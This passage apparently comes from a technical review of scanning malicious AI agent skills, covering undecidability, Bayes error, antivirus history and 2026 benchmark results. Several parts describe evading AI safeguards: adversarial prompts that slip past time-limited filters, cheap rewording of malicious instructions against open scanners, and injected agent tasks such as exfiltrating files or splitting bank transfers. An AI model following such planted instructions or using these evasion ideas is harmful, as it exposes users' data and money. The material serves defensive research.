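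Two other papers support the assumption better than the one Shi and colleagues cite. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a system prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro act as a general-purpose computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download.

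Both papers use a Lag system, a very simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds the one or two symbols prescribed by the rule for that pair to the end of the string, and moves one place along. Lewandowski and colleagues built a Lag system with 1,857 rules that can simulate any computation. They then searched by automated trial and error for a system prompt under which Llama 4 applied every rule correctly. The model always chose its most probable next token, so it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same pair. Checking all 1,857 cases therefore proves that the model will never make a mistake, however long the computation.

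A language model can be an exact interpreter, but only under conditions that an agent reading a stranger's skill does not meet. The experimenters chose the system prompt solely to make the model act as an interpreter, whereas a skill's author has to work with whatever system prompt the agent already has. The model received only two encoded symbols at a time, and the rest of the string, which could grow without limit, was stored outside the model. Real agents usually choose their words with some randomness, have limited memory, and may refuse an instruction.

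The argument for undecidability is more direct for agents that can run code. If a skill has the agent run a bundled program and act on the result, the skill's effect depends on what the program does. The proofs about programs apply to that part, with their usual idealisation of unlimited memory. The case for undecidability is therefore about as good for skills with scripts as for ordinary software. For skills that contain only prose, it rests on an assumption that nobody has established for a working agent.

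Prose is still hard to judge because a model that chooses its words with some randomness may follow an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. The text therefore has a probability of causing harm, which people have to estimate by experiment.

### How often a guard must be wrong

Shi and colleagues go too far in saying that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance, as the work of Amer and colleagues shows. Part (b) of the theorem by Amer and colleagues is about the number of strings, and even infinitely many errors can be extremely rare in use. For any probability distribution over texts, some finite list covers more than, say, 99% of what people will encounter. Even for an undecidable policy, a guard that passes the permitted texts on this list and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted text less than 1% of the time.

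In practice such a guard is an allowlist, a list of approved items. Someone has to classify the items correctly, and no single algorithm can do that for every possible list when the policy is undecidable. People can review the items one by one, but a marketplace constantly receives new skills, and the guard would block each of them until someone reviewed it.

A low average error is also weak protection against someone who is looking for texts the guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden text past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss from each success. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least $20,000, the expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000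 = $10 per use. The bound does not depend on the guard's accuracy on ordinary text or on decidability, so it also applies to policies that have an exact guard.

### Filters that would take too long

An exact guard may exist and still be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that read a prompt before a language model does and have limited time to judge it. Their main theorem starts from any source of innocent prompts. It states that there are a second source, which produces adversarial prompts about as quickly, and a language model, such that the adversarial prompts can induce the model to produce harmful output and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

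- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers have candidates, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The innocent prompts are varied, so the filter cannot simply memorise them.
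- The model is one that Ball and colleagues design for the proof.

They concede that this model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million through a flaw people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but the theorem proves only that some model has this weakness, not that any model in use does.

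The assumption about speed fits a chatbot better than a skill marketplace. Ball and colleagues justify it by asking why anyone would keep an untrusted model if they had a filter just as capable, and who would check the filter. A marketplace would not use its scanner to replace its users' agents, even if the scanner were just as capable. It scans a skill once, and thousands of agents may then load it, so the scanner can spend at least as long on the text as an agent would. The main theorem does not cover such a scanner.

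Two companion theorems cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). But they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, using either a secret key they share or the model's own public key. If a company's agent ran on such a model, the model would be a more serious problem than the skill scanner.

### When the answer is not in the text

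A scanner with unlimited time and memory would still make mistakes if the text didn't contain enough information. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, looked at this problem in AgentDojo and WASP, two collections of tests for prompt injection. One author reviewed all 45 injected tasks and found a plausible scenario for each in which an honest user might ask for the same thing. An instruction to transfer $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000 might come from someone making a down payment under a daily transfer limit. One to make an outsider the owner of a software project might come from a team with a new technical lead.

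Some of the scenarios are far-fetched, such as forwarding a Facebook security code to "a trusted partner", and one person's ability to imagine an honest request doesn't show how often people make one. But the exercise supports the claim that the requested action alone isn't enough to tell whether a request is an attack. Siu and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how well content classifiers can work, because the text cannot establish who issued the command. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) likewise defines security as a relation between an action and its context.

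For prompt injection, the agent's software can often supply the missing fact, since it can track whether a sentence came from the user or from a web page. Knowing the source helps less with skills, because the user has chosen to let the skill's author give instructions and the scanner has no access to the author's purpose.

Statisticians have a formula for the resulting error. Let x be a text, and let η(x) be the probability that an item with this text is malicious. A classifier that sees only x has to treat all items with the same text alike. If it passes them, it is wrong with probability η(x), and if it flags them, it is wrong with probability 1 − η(x). The best it can do is choose the smaller of the two. Averaging over all texts gives the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve, called the Bayes error, which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the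 optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write as

Err* = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}]

where E stands for the average over the texts that the classifier receives.

Suppose two authors, Ana and Ben, publish skills with the same text: "When the work is finished, upload the project folder to the publisher's backup server." Ana runs a backup service, but Ben sells the files. A marketplace receives 1,000 skills, of which 100 have this text, 70 from Ana and 30 from Ben. Of the other 900 skills, 20 are malicious, and all 900 can be classified correctly from their text. The probability that a skill with a given text is malicious, η, is therefore 30/100 = 0.3 for the shared text and either 0 or 1 for every other text. The minimum error is (100/1,000) × 0.3 + (900/1,000) × 0 = 0.03, or 3%.

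| | Pass the shared text | Flag the shared text |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills missed | 30 | 0 |
| Benign skills flagged | 0 | 70 |
| Error rate | 3% | 7% |
| Recall | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| False-positive rate | 0 of 950 (0%) | 70 of 950 (7.4%) |

Deciding at random whether to flag the shared text doesn't help. Flagging it half the time, for example, gives an expected error rate of 5%, halfway between the two columns. The choice with the lowest error rate has a recall of only 40%, so it may not be the best one. If missing a malicious skill is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm, the marketplace does better to flag the shared text despite the higher error rate.

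The 3% limit applies to scanners that use only the text. A scanner that also had data on which author had submitted each skill, and what each was doing with the files, would make no errors in this example. But the detector in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) works without author reputation, platform metadata or a record of the skill's behaviour, because skills may also arrive through channels such as shared files.

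ClawHub's own reviews show how evidence from outside the text can help. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners' results for 67,453 skills with the marketplace's final verdicts. For 50 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, no scanner had raised a finding. ClawHub based those 50 verdicts on the skills' origin, metadata and moderation context. A language model made nearly all of the final verdicts, so some may be wrong, and a better scanner might have found something in the text of the 50 skills. These cases therefore illustrate what context can add, but they don't measure the Bayes error.

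Koc and colleagues also report that one scanner's warning about data leaving the user's machine appeared on more skills with a clean verdict (1,196) than with a suspicious one (996). They explain that sending data out is legitimate when the skill discloses it and needs it for its purpose, as when an email summariser delivers its summaries to a channel the user has chosen. There were many more clean skills overall, so the warning still appeared on a somewhat larger share of suspicious skills (3.9%) than of clean ones (2.9%). The warning is weak evidence of a problem, and its weight in a given case depends on whether the skill discloses the transfer and needs it for its purpose.

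The Bayes error for real skills is hard to estimate because η(x) is unknown. One method is to have many people label each item and treat the share who say "malicious" as an estimate of η. Ushio and colleagues show that this method can overestimate the minimum error, using a well-known set of small photographs. People had labelled shrunken versions of the photographs, which made the task harder, and the estimated minimum error was higher than the error rate of an existing image classifier. A true minimum cannot be higher than that. Security reviewers who disagree about a skill may likewise lack time or expertise, in which case their disagreement would overstate how ambiguous the text is.

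## The historical record: four decades of antivirus scanning

Antivirus companies learned early that a perfect scanner was impossible, so they built imperfect ones. *Scanners of the Year 2000* (Gryaznov, 1995) cites Cohen's proof but notes that it doesn't rule out a scanner that is right 90 or even 99% of the time. Virus authors could get the same scanners as everyone else and test their viruses against them. Antivirus software therefore provides a long record of how well imperfect scanning works against people who adapt to it.

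### Fixed signatures

The first viruses to infect files made exact copies of themselves. An analyst with a sample could pick out a signature, a sequence of bytes that occurred in every copy and, ideally, in no legitimate program. A scanner then searched files for every signature on its list. Bontchev (1992) notes in *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them* that an analyst could often add a signature quickly, without fully understanding the virus. The scanner could also catch a virus before it ran, and identifying the virus helped the user work out what damage to look for.

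Scanners needed constant updating because they found only viruses that their makers had already seen. Bontchev counted about 1,600 viruses in 1992, with up to 100 new ones appearing each month. Nachenberg's *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997) puts the total at more than 10,000 by November 1996. Bontchev suggested that scanners were partly responsible for the number of variants, because a virus could so easily be modified to get past a particular scanner. He considered an out-of-date scanner worse than none because it gave its user a false sense of security.

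### Viruses that changed their appearance

Virus writers then began encrypting their viruses, so that most of the code looked different in each infected file. Each copy carried a short routine to decrypt the rest. This routine stayed the same, so analysts took their signatures from it. Nachenberg writes that most of these routines had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough to recognise them. But a short signature is more likely to appear in a harmless program, so developers added a second check to scanners that tried to undo the encryption and examine the code underneath.

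Polymorphic viruses also varied the unscrambling routine. Each carried a mutation engine, a program that wrote a new routine for every infection, and the most complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of routines. Analysts had to study each engine and write a separate program to recognise its routines. This was slow, and the programs were prone to false alarms because some of the routines looked like ordinary code.

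A virus author known as Dark Avenger released a mutation engine that let people make polymorphic viruses who couldn't have written such an engine themselves. *Hunting for metamorphic* reports that when Bontchev tested scanners on files infected by viruses using this engine, most scanners missed some of the files, occasionally as many as 10%. Even a small miss rate matters when a virus spreads by itself. If the user replaces only the files the scanner flags, the virus keeps spreading from the missed files, and eventually every infected file on the machine may be one the scanner misses.

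### Heuristics

Heuristic scanners looked for traits typical of viruses in general, so they might catch a virus that no analyst had seen. Gryaznov lists six traits of a very simple virus, including searching the disk for programs, opening them and writing to the end of each. Some harmless programs, including antivirus software, do the same, so he also used negative rules. For example, a program that holds a long dialogue with its user is unlikely to be a virus.

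He tested five heuristic scanners, with their signatures switched off, on about 7,400 infected files and 13,600 clean ones. Three of them had a high-sensitivity mode, which typically ignored the negative rules and reported any program with one or two suspicious traits.

| Scanner | Recall, normal mode | False-positive rate, normal mode | Recall, high sensitivity | False-positive rate, high sensitivity |
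|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindVirus | 80.0% | 0% | – | – |
| A | 57.6% | 0.08% | 87.7% | 2.75% |
| B | 52.4% | 0.13% | 82.7% | 2.84% |
| C | 77.2% | 0.21% | – | – |
| D | 77.9% | 0.17% | 83.5% | 1.82% |

FindVirus has the best figures in normal mode, but Gryaznov wrote its heuristics, and the clean files were the ones his company used to test for false alarms. The comparison between modes is more trustworthy because it compares each scanner with itself. In sensitive mode, Scanner A gained 30 percentage points of recall, but its false alarms rose from 11 to 371. Gryaznov adds that magazine reviewers usually tested only detection, which rewarded the sensitive mode, while users mostly ran scanners on clean disks and would notice the false alarms.

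The same trade-off appears in a later experiment. *The real reason why malware detection is hard* (2022), by an analyst at the antivirus company G DATA, describes a heuristic from the analyst's 2014 master's thesis that looked for oddities in the structure of program files. Tested on 103,275 malicious and 49,814 clean files, it detected 98.5% of the malicious files but also flagged 8.8% of the clean ones. When the analyst tightened it to flag only 0.17% of the clean files, it detected 37.8% of the malicious ones.

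By 1995, according to Gryaznov, some virus authors were avoiding the most obvious suspicious traits and imitating harmless programs to evade heuristics. Heuristics remained useful because most virus authors were not so inventive. Shipp argues in *What's next* that very few viruses are truly new and most build on earlier ones, so heuristic software has a good chance of catching them.

### Emulation

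A polymorphic virus has to restore its original code before that code can run, however much its appearance varies. In the mid-1990s, several companies began to exploit this with a technique called generic decryption. As Nachenberg describes it, the scanner loads a suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer in which the program can do no damage. As the program runs, any polymorphic virus in it unscrambles itself, and the scanner searches the simulated memory at regular intervals for ordinary signatures.

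The scanner still searches by comparing bytes, but it has to run the program to get the bytes it needs. In this respect, antivirus scanners had begun to use dynamic analysis by the mid-1990s.

Virus authors often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine, and an analyst could now add detection for the resulting virus in minutes or hours. False alarms also fell, because the scanner was again matching the unchanging body of the virus.

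An emulator has no clear point at which to stop running a clean program, so the scanner needs a time limit. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes per program would expose almost all polymorphic viruses, but the average user would find that too slow, and a much shorter limit would miss some. He compares choosing the limit to the halting problem. He also warns that some kinds of polymorphic virus defeat emulation and may be no harder to write than the others. Metamorphic viruses pose a further problem because they rewrite their whole code and may have no unchanging body to reveal. Virus writers also use polymorphism in scripts and in macros, the small programs inside office documents. *Macro and script virus polymorphism*, by Bontchev and Tocheva, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this.

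### Monitoring and reputation

Two other defences were available in 1992. Behaviour monitors blocked risky operations or asked the user about them, but Bontchev thought they were even weaker than scanners. Personal computers then had no memory protection, so a virus could disable the monitor, and legitimate programs set off so many false alarms that users were likely to overlook a real one.

An integrity checker records a checksum of each program, a short value calculated from its contents, and reports any later change. Bontchev called integrity checking the strongest defence of its day and expected it to become more common. It needed no updates for new viruses, but it reported an infection only afterwards and could not distinguish an infection from a software update. Some viruses exploited this by altering only files that were changing anyway. Three years later Gryaznov found that most people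 still relied on scanners alone. He explained that monitors and integrity checkers act only once a virus is running and often leave the user to decide whether it is a virus.

Both ideas survive in current products. Operating systems now protect memory, which makes a monitor harder to disable. Antivirus companies compare a file's fingerprint with central databases, rather than only comparing the file with an earlier version on the same machine. AV-TEST's *Endurance Test* says that every product uses a whitelist of known clean files and queries the company's servers about any file it does not recognise. The servers can also hold detection rules. According to AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), keeping part of the protection there prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules.

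### How well antivirus software works now

AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory, tested 20 consumer antivirus products on 10,000 malicious files in March 2026. Each product scanned the files offline and again online. The testers then ran the files that the scans had missed to see whether the product would stop them or reverse the damage.

| Files stopped after | Average | Lowest | Highest | Average number missed |
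|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline scan | 91.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% | 880 |
| Online scan | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% | 320 |
| Running the remaining files | 99.79% | 99.09% | 99.98% | 21 |

The offline scan comes closest to static scanning, although it may include emulation. When products can contact the company's servers, they catch more than half of the files they missed offline, and they catch most of the rest by watching them run. Panda had the lowest offline detection rate, at 56.1%, but stopped 99.17% of the files when all three methods were used.

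These figures describe recent, widespread malware rather than brand-new attacks. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples about a month before the test, which gave companies time to add detection for them. But it also cut the collection to 10,000 by removing files that every product had detected, which made the final set harder to detect than the original. Half of the 20 products use one of three detection engines, so the test contains fewer than 20 independent results.

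Another laboratory, AV-TEST, includes newer attacks in its tests. In May and June 2026 it tested 16 products with all their layers of protection switched on. AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026) gives an average protection rate of 99.9% against 224 previously unknown attacks from the web and email, and 100% against 11,772 widespread malicious files from the preceding four weeks.

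False alarms were rare in the same test, averaging 2 in 1,223,746 legitimate files, or about 0.00016%. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that in March and April AV-TEST had copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to each test computer, and that 13 of 14 products flagged hardly any. The exception, EnigmaSoft, raised 15 false alarms and blocked two applications. Although that false alarm rate was only 0.001%, AV-TEST marked the product down to 3.5 points out of 6 for usability. G DATA tolerates only rates below 0.001%, because antivirus software acts automatically and can wreck a system by removing the wrong file. The Windows folder alone holds about 500,000 files, so a rate of 5% would mean 25,000 of them were wrongly flagged.

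### Where the low false-alarm rates come from

AV-TEST's average is about a thousand times lower than the 0.17% that the G DATA analyst reached by examining file structure alone. The comparison is rough because it sets one student's heuristic against complete commercial products. But much of the difference comes from information outside the file, above all whether the file is already known to be clean.

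AV-Comparatives says that false-alarm rates can be higher offline, when a product cannot reach the whitelist on its vendor's servers. Its appendix, *Details of False Alarms* (2026), estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged file. Files with hundreds of thousands of users seldom appear in such a test because vendors have usually whitelisted them or correct the error very quickly, so the remaining false alarms mostly involve rare files. In its March test, AV-Comparatives recorded between 2 and 54 false alarms per product but does not give the number of clean files, so these counts cannot be compared with AV-TEST's rates.

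Antivirus vendors disputing a false alarm sometimes argue that the file was too new and was still waiting to be whitelisted. AV-Comparatives reasonably rejects this excuse, since the file was harmless all along. A vendor that makes this argument also concedes that its product could not recognise the file as harmless by examining it.

G DATA's article, by contrast, calls allowlisting a last resort, because attackers can abuse whatever trait puts a program on the list and new versions of legitimate programs appear every day. A company that used a list to correct a bad heuristic would never finish adding to it. This is a good argument against substituting a list for accurate detection, but it doesn't show that current products could maintain their false-alarm rates without one. None of these tests measured false alarms with the allowlists switched off, so it is unknown how much the lists reduce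 them.

A skill marketplace has much less of this information. If a million people had used trip-weather for a year without trouble, a scanner could reasonably suppress its warning about the weather key. A skill uploaded this morning has no such history. Fingerprints help only with exact copies, because changing one word of SKILL.md changes the fingerprint. A marketplace can record who published a skill and how many people installed it, but new authors and niche skills will have short records, so the false alarms will tend to involve them.

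### Instructions compared with programs

Emulation worked against polymorphic viruses because all variants of a virus could be reduced to one standard version, called a normal form, just as 2/4 and 3/6 both reduce to 1/2. Each variant scrambled the virus's code differently, but running any of them in the emulator restored the same bytes, which the scanner could then search for.

Ordinary language has no equivalent procedure. "Send the file to this address" and "make sure our colleague there has a copy" may lead an agent to do the same thing, but no calculation reduces both to the same sentence. A language model can summarise each instruction, and similar summaries would be useful evidence that the two mean the same thing, but each summary is a judgement and can be wrong. The closest counterpart to emulation is dynamic analysis with an agent, but two runs may differ, whereas an emulator gets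 the same result each time it runs the same program on the same input.

Text is also much easier to vary than machine code. A mutation engine took weeks or months to write because it had to produce working code every time, but anyone can rephrase a sentence, and a language model can do it in seconds. Nachenberg's comparison of months for the attacker with hours for the analyst therefore does not apply to agent instructions.

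A third disadvantage is that attackers can privately test their drafts against openly available scanners as often as they like. Virus authors could do this too, but they had less access to detection rules on a company's servers. Openness also lets honest authors fix risky instructions before publishing and outside researchers find the scanner's errors. A marketplace could get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by combining an open scanner with private rules.

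Other differences favour the defender. In the 1990s, a company that had identified a virus still had to get an update to every user, and Gryaznov complains that even monthly updates often came a month late. A marketplace can immediately stop new downloads of a skill by withdrawing it, and can rescan its whole catalogue whenever it learns of a new attack. Withdrawal doesn't by itself remove installed copies, and it doesn't affect skills that people pass around as files.

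The other advantage is that scanners can now use language models. A signature scanner finds only wording that someone has listed, but a model can recognise a request to hand over a password even when the wording is new. An attacker also has to keep the instruction clear enough for the agent to follow, so another model can often interpret it too. This is an improvement on the scanners of the 1990s, although classifiers can still fail on unfamiliar attacks and the model may itself be open to manipulation.

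Email filtering is the older security task most like scanning agent skills, because much of the evidence is in ordinary language. In the *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested eleven email security products and described phishing messages that were difficult to block because no single part revealed them as phishing. The text used a plausible pretext such as an invoice, the sender's systems looked legitimate, and the link led to a page that could appear benign to a static scanner.

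### Whether scanning is futile or raises attackers' costs

A sceptic can argue from this record that static scanning will work poorly on agent instructions. After four decades of work, and with enormous collections of samples, offline scans still miss almost 9% of widespread malware on average. Antivirus products reach 99.79% only when they also use outside data and monitor programs as they run, so that figure is poor evidence for scanners that only read files. Agent instructions are also easier to vary than viruses, and attackers can discard every draft that a scanner flags. The malicious skills that reach users would then be mostly ones that scanners miss, and labelling them "safe" would do harm by encouraging people to install them.

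The case for scanning starts with evidence from real attacks. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), a study of a large, stable population of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, and that surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses were infected. The epidemic threshold partly explains this. A virus dies out if each infected machine passes it to fewer than one other machine, on average, before someone removes it. A scanner can therefore stop an outbreak even if it misses some copies.

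That argument doesn't apply to an ordinary malicious skill, because users get it from the marketplace, not from each other. A single version that passes the scanner can reach thousands of people. G DATA's case for layers does apply. A method that detects only 20% of malicious files is worth having if it catches some that the other layers miss and adds few false alarms. Static scanning also takes few resources and acts before anything runs, so even a scanner that catches only some malicious skills leaves less work for slower defences.

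How much a scanner raises an attacker's costs depends on what each failed attempt costs. For example, a hypothetical attacker earns $300 from each malicious skill that gets published, and pays $1 to rewrite the text and $20 for the new publisher account that every submission needs. If the scanner blocks 95% of the attacker's submissions and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 20 submissions on average, which cost 20 × $21 = $420, so the attack loses money. If the scanner blocks only 80%, the attacker needs five submissions on average, which cost $105, so the attack is profitable.

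If the attacker has a private copy of the scanner with the 95% recall, the 20 rewrites cost $20, but only the last one needs an account, so the total is $40 and the attack is profitable again. The scanner loses nearly all of its deterrent effect even though its recall hasn't changed.

The calculation assumes that rewrites pass or fail independently, which is roughly true for a scanner that matches wording. A scanner that judges meaning may flag every rewrite with the same evident purpose, forcing the attacker to design a different attack, which costs more than $1. Private rules would also restore some of the cost, because the attacker could test them only by submitting a skill and risking the account.

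## Controlled tests of scanners for agent skills

In 2026 several research groups ran scanners on agent skills already labeled malicious or benign. These tests are more direct evidence of how well scanning works on skills than the history of antivirus software. Their results varied widely. One set of rules wrongly flagged 82% of the benign skills in its test, while another static scanner flagged only 1.2%.

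### Four scanner set-ups on 140 skills

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 700 skills, 400 malicious and 300 benign, for *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They used 560 to develop their own detector and tune the scanners they compared it with, and kept the other 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign) for the final test. They put skills with identical contents in the same group, so no test skill was an exact copy of one of the 560.

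The researchers tested three existing tools. They ran YARA with public collections of rules for detecting malware in general. Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor looks for backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, in open-source software. Cisco's Skill Scanner is the only one of the three made for agent skills, and the researchers ran it both with and without its optional language model. For that model they used Qwen3 8B, which is small by current standards at 8 billion parameters.

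YARA and OSS-Detect-Backdoor produce lists of alerts, so the researchers had to decide how many alerts would classify a skill as malicious. They used the development skills to set the threshold at 11 for YARA, 6 for OSS-Detect-Backdoor and 1 for Cisco's scanner without the model. For Cisco's scanner with the model, they used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe.

| Set-up | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Recall | Benign skills flagged (of 60) | False-positive rate | F1 |
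|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YARA | 73 | 0.91 | 49 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 0.91 | 33 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with Qwen3 8B | 68 | 0.85 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 0.33 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The last column combines precision and recall into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a scanner that makes no mistakes and low if either precision or recall is low. It also depends on the mix of malicious and benign skills in the test. A scanner that flagged all 140 skills would have a recall of 1, a precision of 80/140 = 0.57 and an F1 of 0.73. YARA and Cisco's scanner with the small model both score slightly below that.

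YARA's recall of 0.91 is similarly unimpressive. Flagging 82% of the skills at random would catch about 82% of the malicious ones, so YARA's rules improve on chance by only about 10 percentage points. Cisco's scanner without the model has the best result of the four, improving on chance by 36 points, but it still flags more than half of the harmless skills.

Switching on the small language model made Cisco's scanner worse in both respects. The researchers also changed how they reached a verdict, but that doesn't explain the extra false alarms. Without the model, they counted a skill as malicious if it triggered an alert of any severity, whereas with the model they used the scanner's own verdict, which normally requires a high or critical finding. The model was probably raising serious findings about harmless skills.

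### More alerts for harmless skills

On average, OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised 11.7 alerts on a benign skill and 6.3 on a malicious one, while YARA raised 105.8 and 60.1. The medians were much closer, at 1 and 2 alerts for OSS-Detect-Backdoor and about 55 for both groups with YARA. A typical benign skill therefore drew about as many alerts as a typical malicious one. The benign averages were higher because a minority of benign skills drew very many alerts, including one that drew 814 from YARA.

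Neither tool's rules were written for skills. They match operations that malware often performs, such as opening a network connection or encoding data, but legitimate skills do these things too. Matches also tend to increase with the amount of code, so a large, harmless skill can set off hundreds of alerts, while a malicious skill may need only one sentence. Size is a likely explanation, but nobody has measured its effect, and Truong-Le and colleagues don't report how large the skills were.

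Changing the threshold would not have made OSS-Detect-Backdoor or YARA effective. On the development skills, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen malicious skill had more alerts than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%, and the result was 49% for OSS-Detect-Backdoor, 47% for YARA and 72% for Cisco's scanner.

### What running the skills added

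The researchers' own detector has three layers. The static layer applies 58,674 general rules for suspicious code. The dynamic layer gives the skill to an agent in an isolated container for up to five minutes and records the agent's commands, network traffic and file changes. The agent tries the skill's safe steps with dummy data and notes any dangerous ones it skips. In the final layer, a group of language models studies the skill and the evidence and reaches a verdict.

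Truong-Le and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. They ran four versions of the final layer on the 140 test skills, varying only the evidence the models received.

| Evidence given to the models | Recall | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content alone | 0.68 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static evidence | 0.35 | 3 | 0.50 |
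| Content and dynamic evidence | 0.79 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content and both kinds of evidence | 0.85 | 5 | 0.89 |

The models caught nine more malicious skills with dynamic evidence than with the content alone, and false alarms fell from 21 to 5. This is direct evidence that dynamic analysis helped this system, although the test was small and each skill ran in the sandbox only once.

Static evidence alone nearly eliminated false alarms but halved recall. Adding it to the dynamic evidence helped the models find five more malicious skills with no downside. Recall may have dropped with static evidence alone because the models took a lack of serious rule matches as a sign that a skill was harmless. They also finished in a median of 95 seconds with static evidence, instead of 320, which is consistent with their investigating less.

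Some of the gain from dynamic evidence may come from the agent that collected it, Claude Opus 4.8, which is probably a much better reader than the models in the final layer. In that layer, Qwen3 8B investigated, while a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 planned the work and judged the results. Opus read each skill, decided which steps were dangerous and recorded why it skipped them. Under the researchers' scoring rules, a dangerous instruction that the agent found in the skill and declined to carry out could earn at least 85 points out of 100, and the threshold for classifying a skill as malicious was 35. The "dynamic" evidence therefore included a strong model's judgement of the text. A fifth version, in which Opus only read the skills, would have shown how much of the improvement came from running them.

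The full pipeline and Cisco's scanner with Qwen3 8B each caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, but the pipeline raised 5 false alarms and Cisco's scanner raised 40. The pipeline also used far larger models, a sandbox and a database of threat reports. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate the effect of their design from that of the models.

One of the pipeline's five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup. Like the script in trip-weather, it sends the user's key to the online service that the key is for. Its instructions also include the vendor's usual installation command, which downloads and immediately runs a script. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold. One finding in the report described the command as a benign setup step, but another described it as remote code execution, and the final verdict was "malware" with a score of 92.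 The pipeline had all the information it needed to clear the skill but still misjudged its purpose.

### Far fewer errors without running anything

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a scanner that never runs the skill. The scanner first flags suspicious behaviour using fixed rules, tracing of values through the code, and a language model that reads the instructions. In a second step, called validation, a language model checks each flag against the files. It must confirm that the behaviour is a working part of the skill and not, for example, a quoted warning. It must also confirm that content the user doesn't control can steer the behaviour, and that the result would exceed what the user authorised. The model has to quote evidence for each point, and the scanner discards quotations that don't occur in the files.

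Tests of the scanner used two collections of labelled skills, SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench. On all 5,520 skills in SkillTrustBench, the scanner had a recall of 95.1% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. On a random sample of 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench, its recall was 91.0% and its false-positive rate was 1.2%.

They also ran an ablation, on a 556-skill subset of SkillTrustBench:

| Parts of the scanner in use | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
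|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 68.2% | 27.7% | 0.758 |
| Language model | 94.2% | 6.9% | 0.956 |
| Fixed rules and language model | 96.5% | 33.5% | 0.916 |
| Language model, then validation | 95.8% | 4.6% | 0.969 |
| Fixed rules and language model, then validation | 96.0% | 4.6% | 0.970 |

Nearly all of the scanner's performance comes from the language model. The fixed rules add many false alarms, which validation then removes, and the finished scanner is hardly better with the rules than without them. Used alone, the rules have a lower F1 than flagging every skill, which would score 0.82 on this subset because 70% of its skills count as positive.

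Gandhi and colleagues compared their scanner with four others using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same model used for the benchmark's own ranking. Cisco's scanner had similar recall to theirs on the 556 skills but many more false alarms. SkillSieve flagged 0.6% of the benign skills but caught only 55.4% of the others. SkillSieve and a fourth tool, AgentSkillsScanner, save money by using simple static filters to decide which skills a language model should read. The filters had passed as safe more than 97% of the skills these two tools missed. A cheap filter can therefore undo the advantage of a good model if the model never reads the skills the filter passes.

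The results weaken any general claim that a scanner has to run a skill to judge it well. A language model that only read the skills made fewer errors on these benchmarks than Truong-Le and colleagues' full pipeline made in its own test. However, the two groups used different benchmarks, and those differences could account for much of the gap.

### How the benchmarks label their skills

Tencent Zhuque Lab, a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, created SkillTrustBench with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. According to the lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), they started with 62,652 real skills, took a balanced sample and injected attacks into some of them. The resulting benchmark has 2,863 malicious skills, 1,014 suspicious ones and 1,643 normal ones. Its risk categories include insecure coding by developers who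 mean no harm, such as leaving a password in the code.

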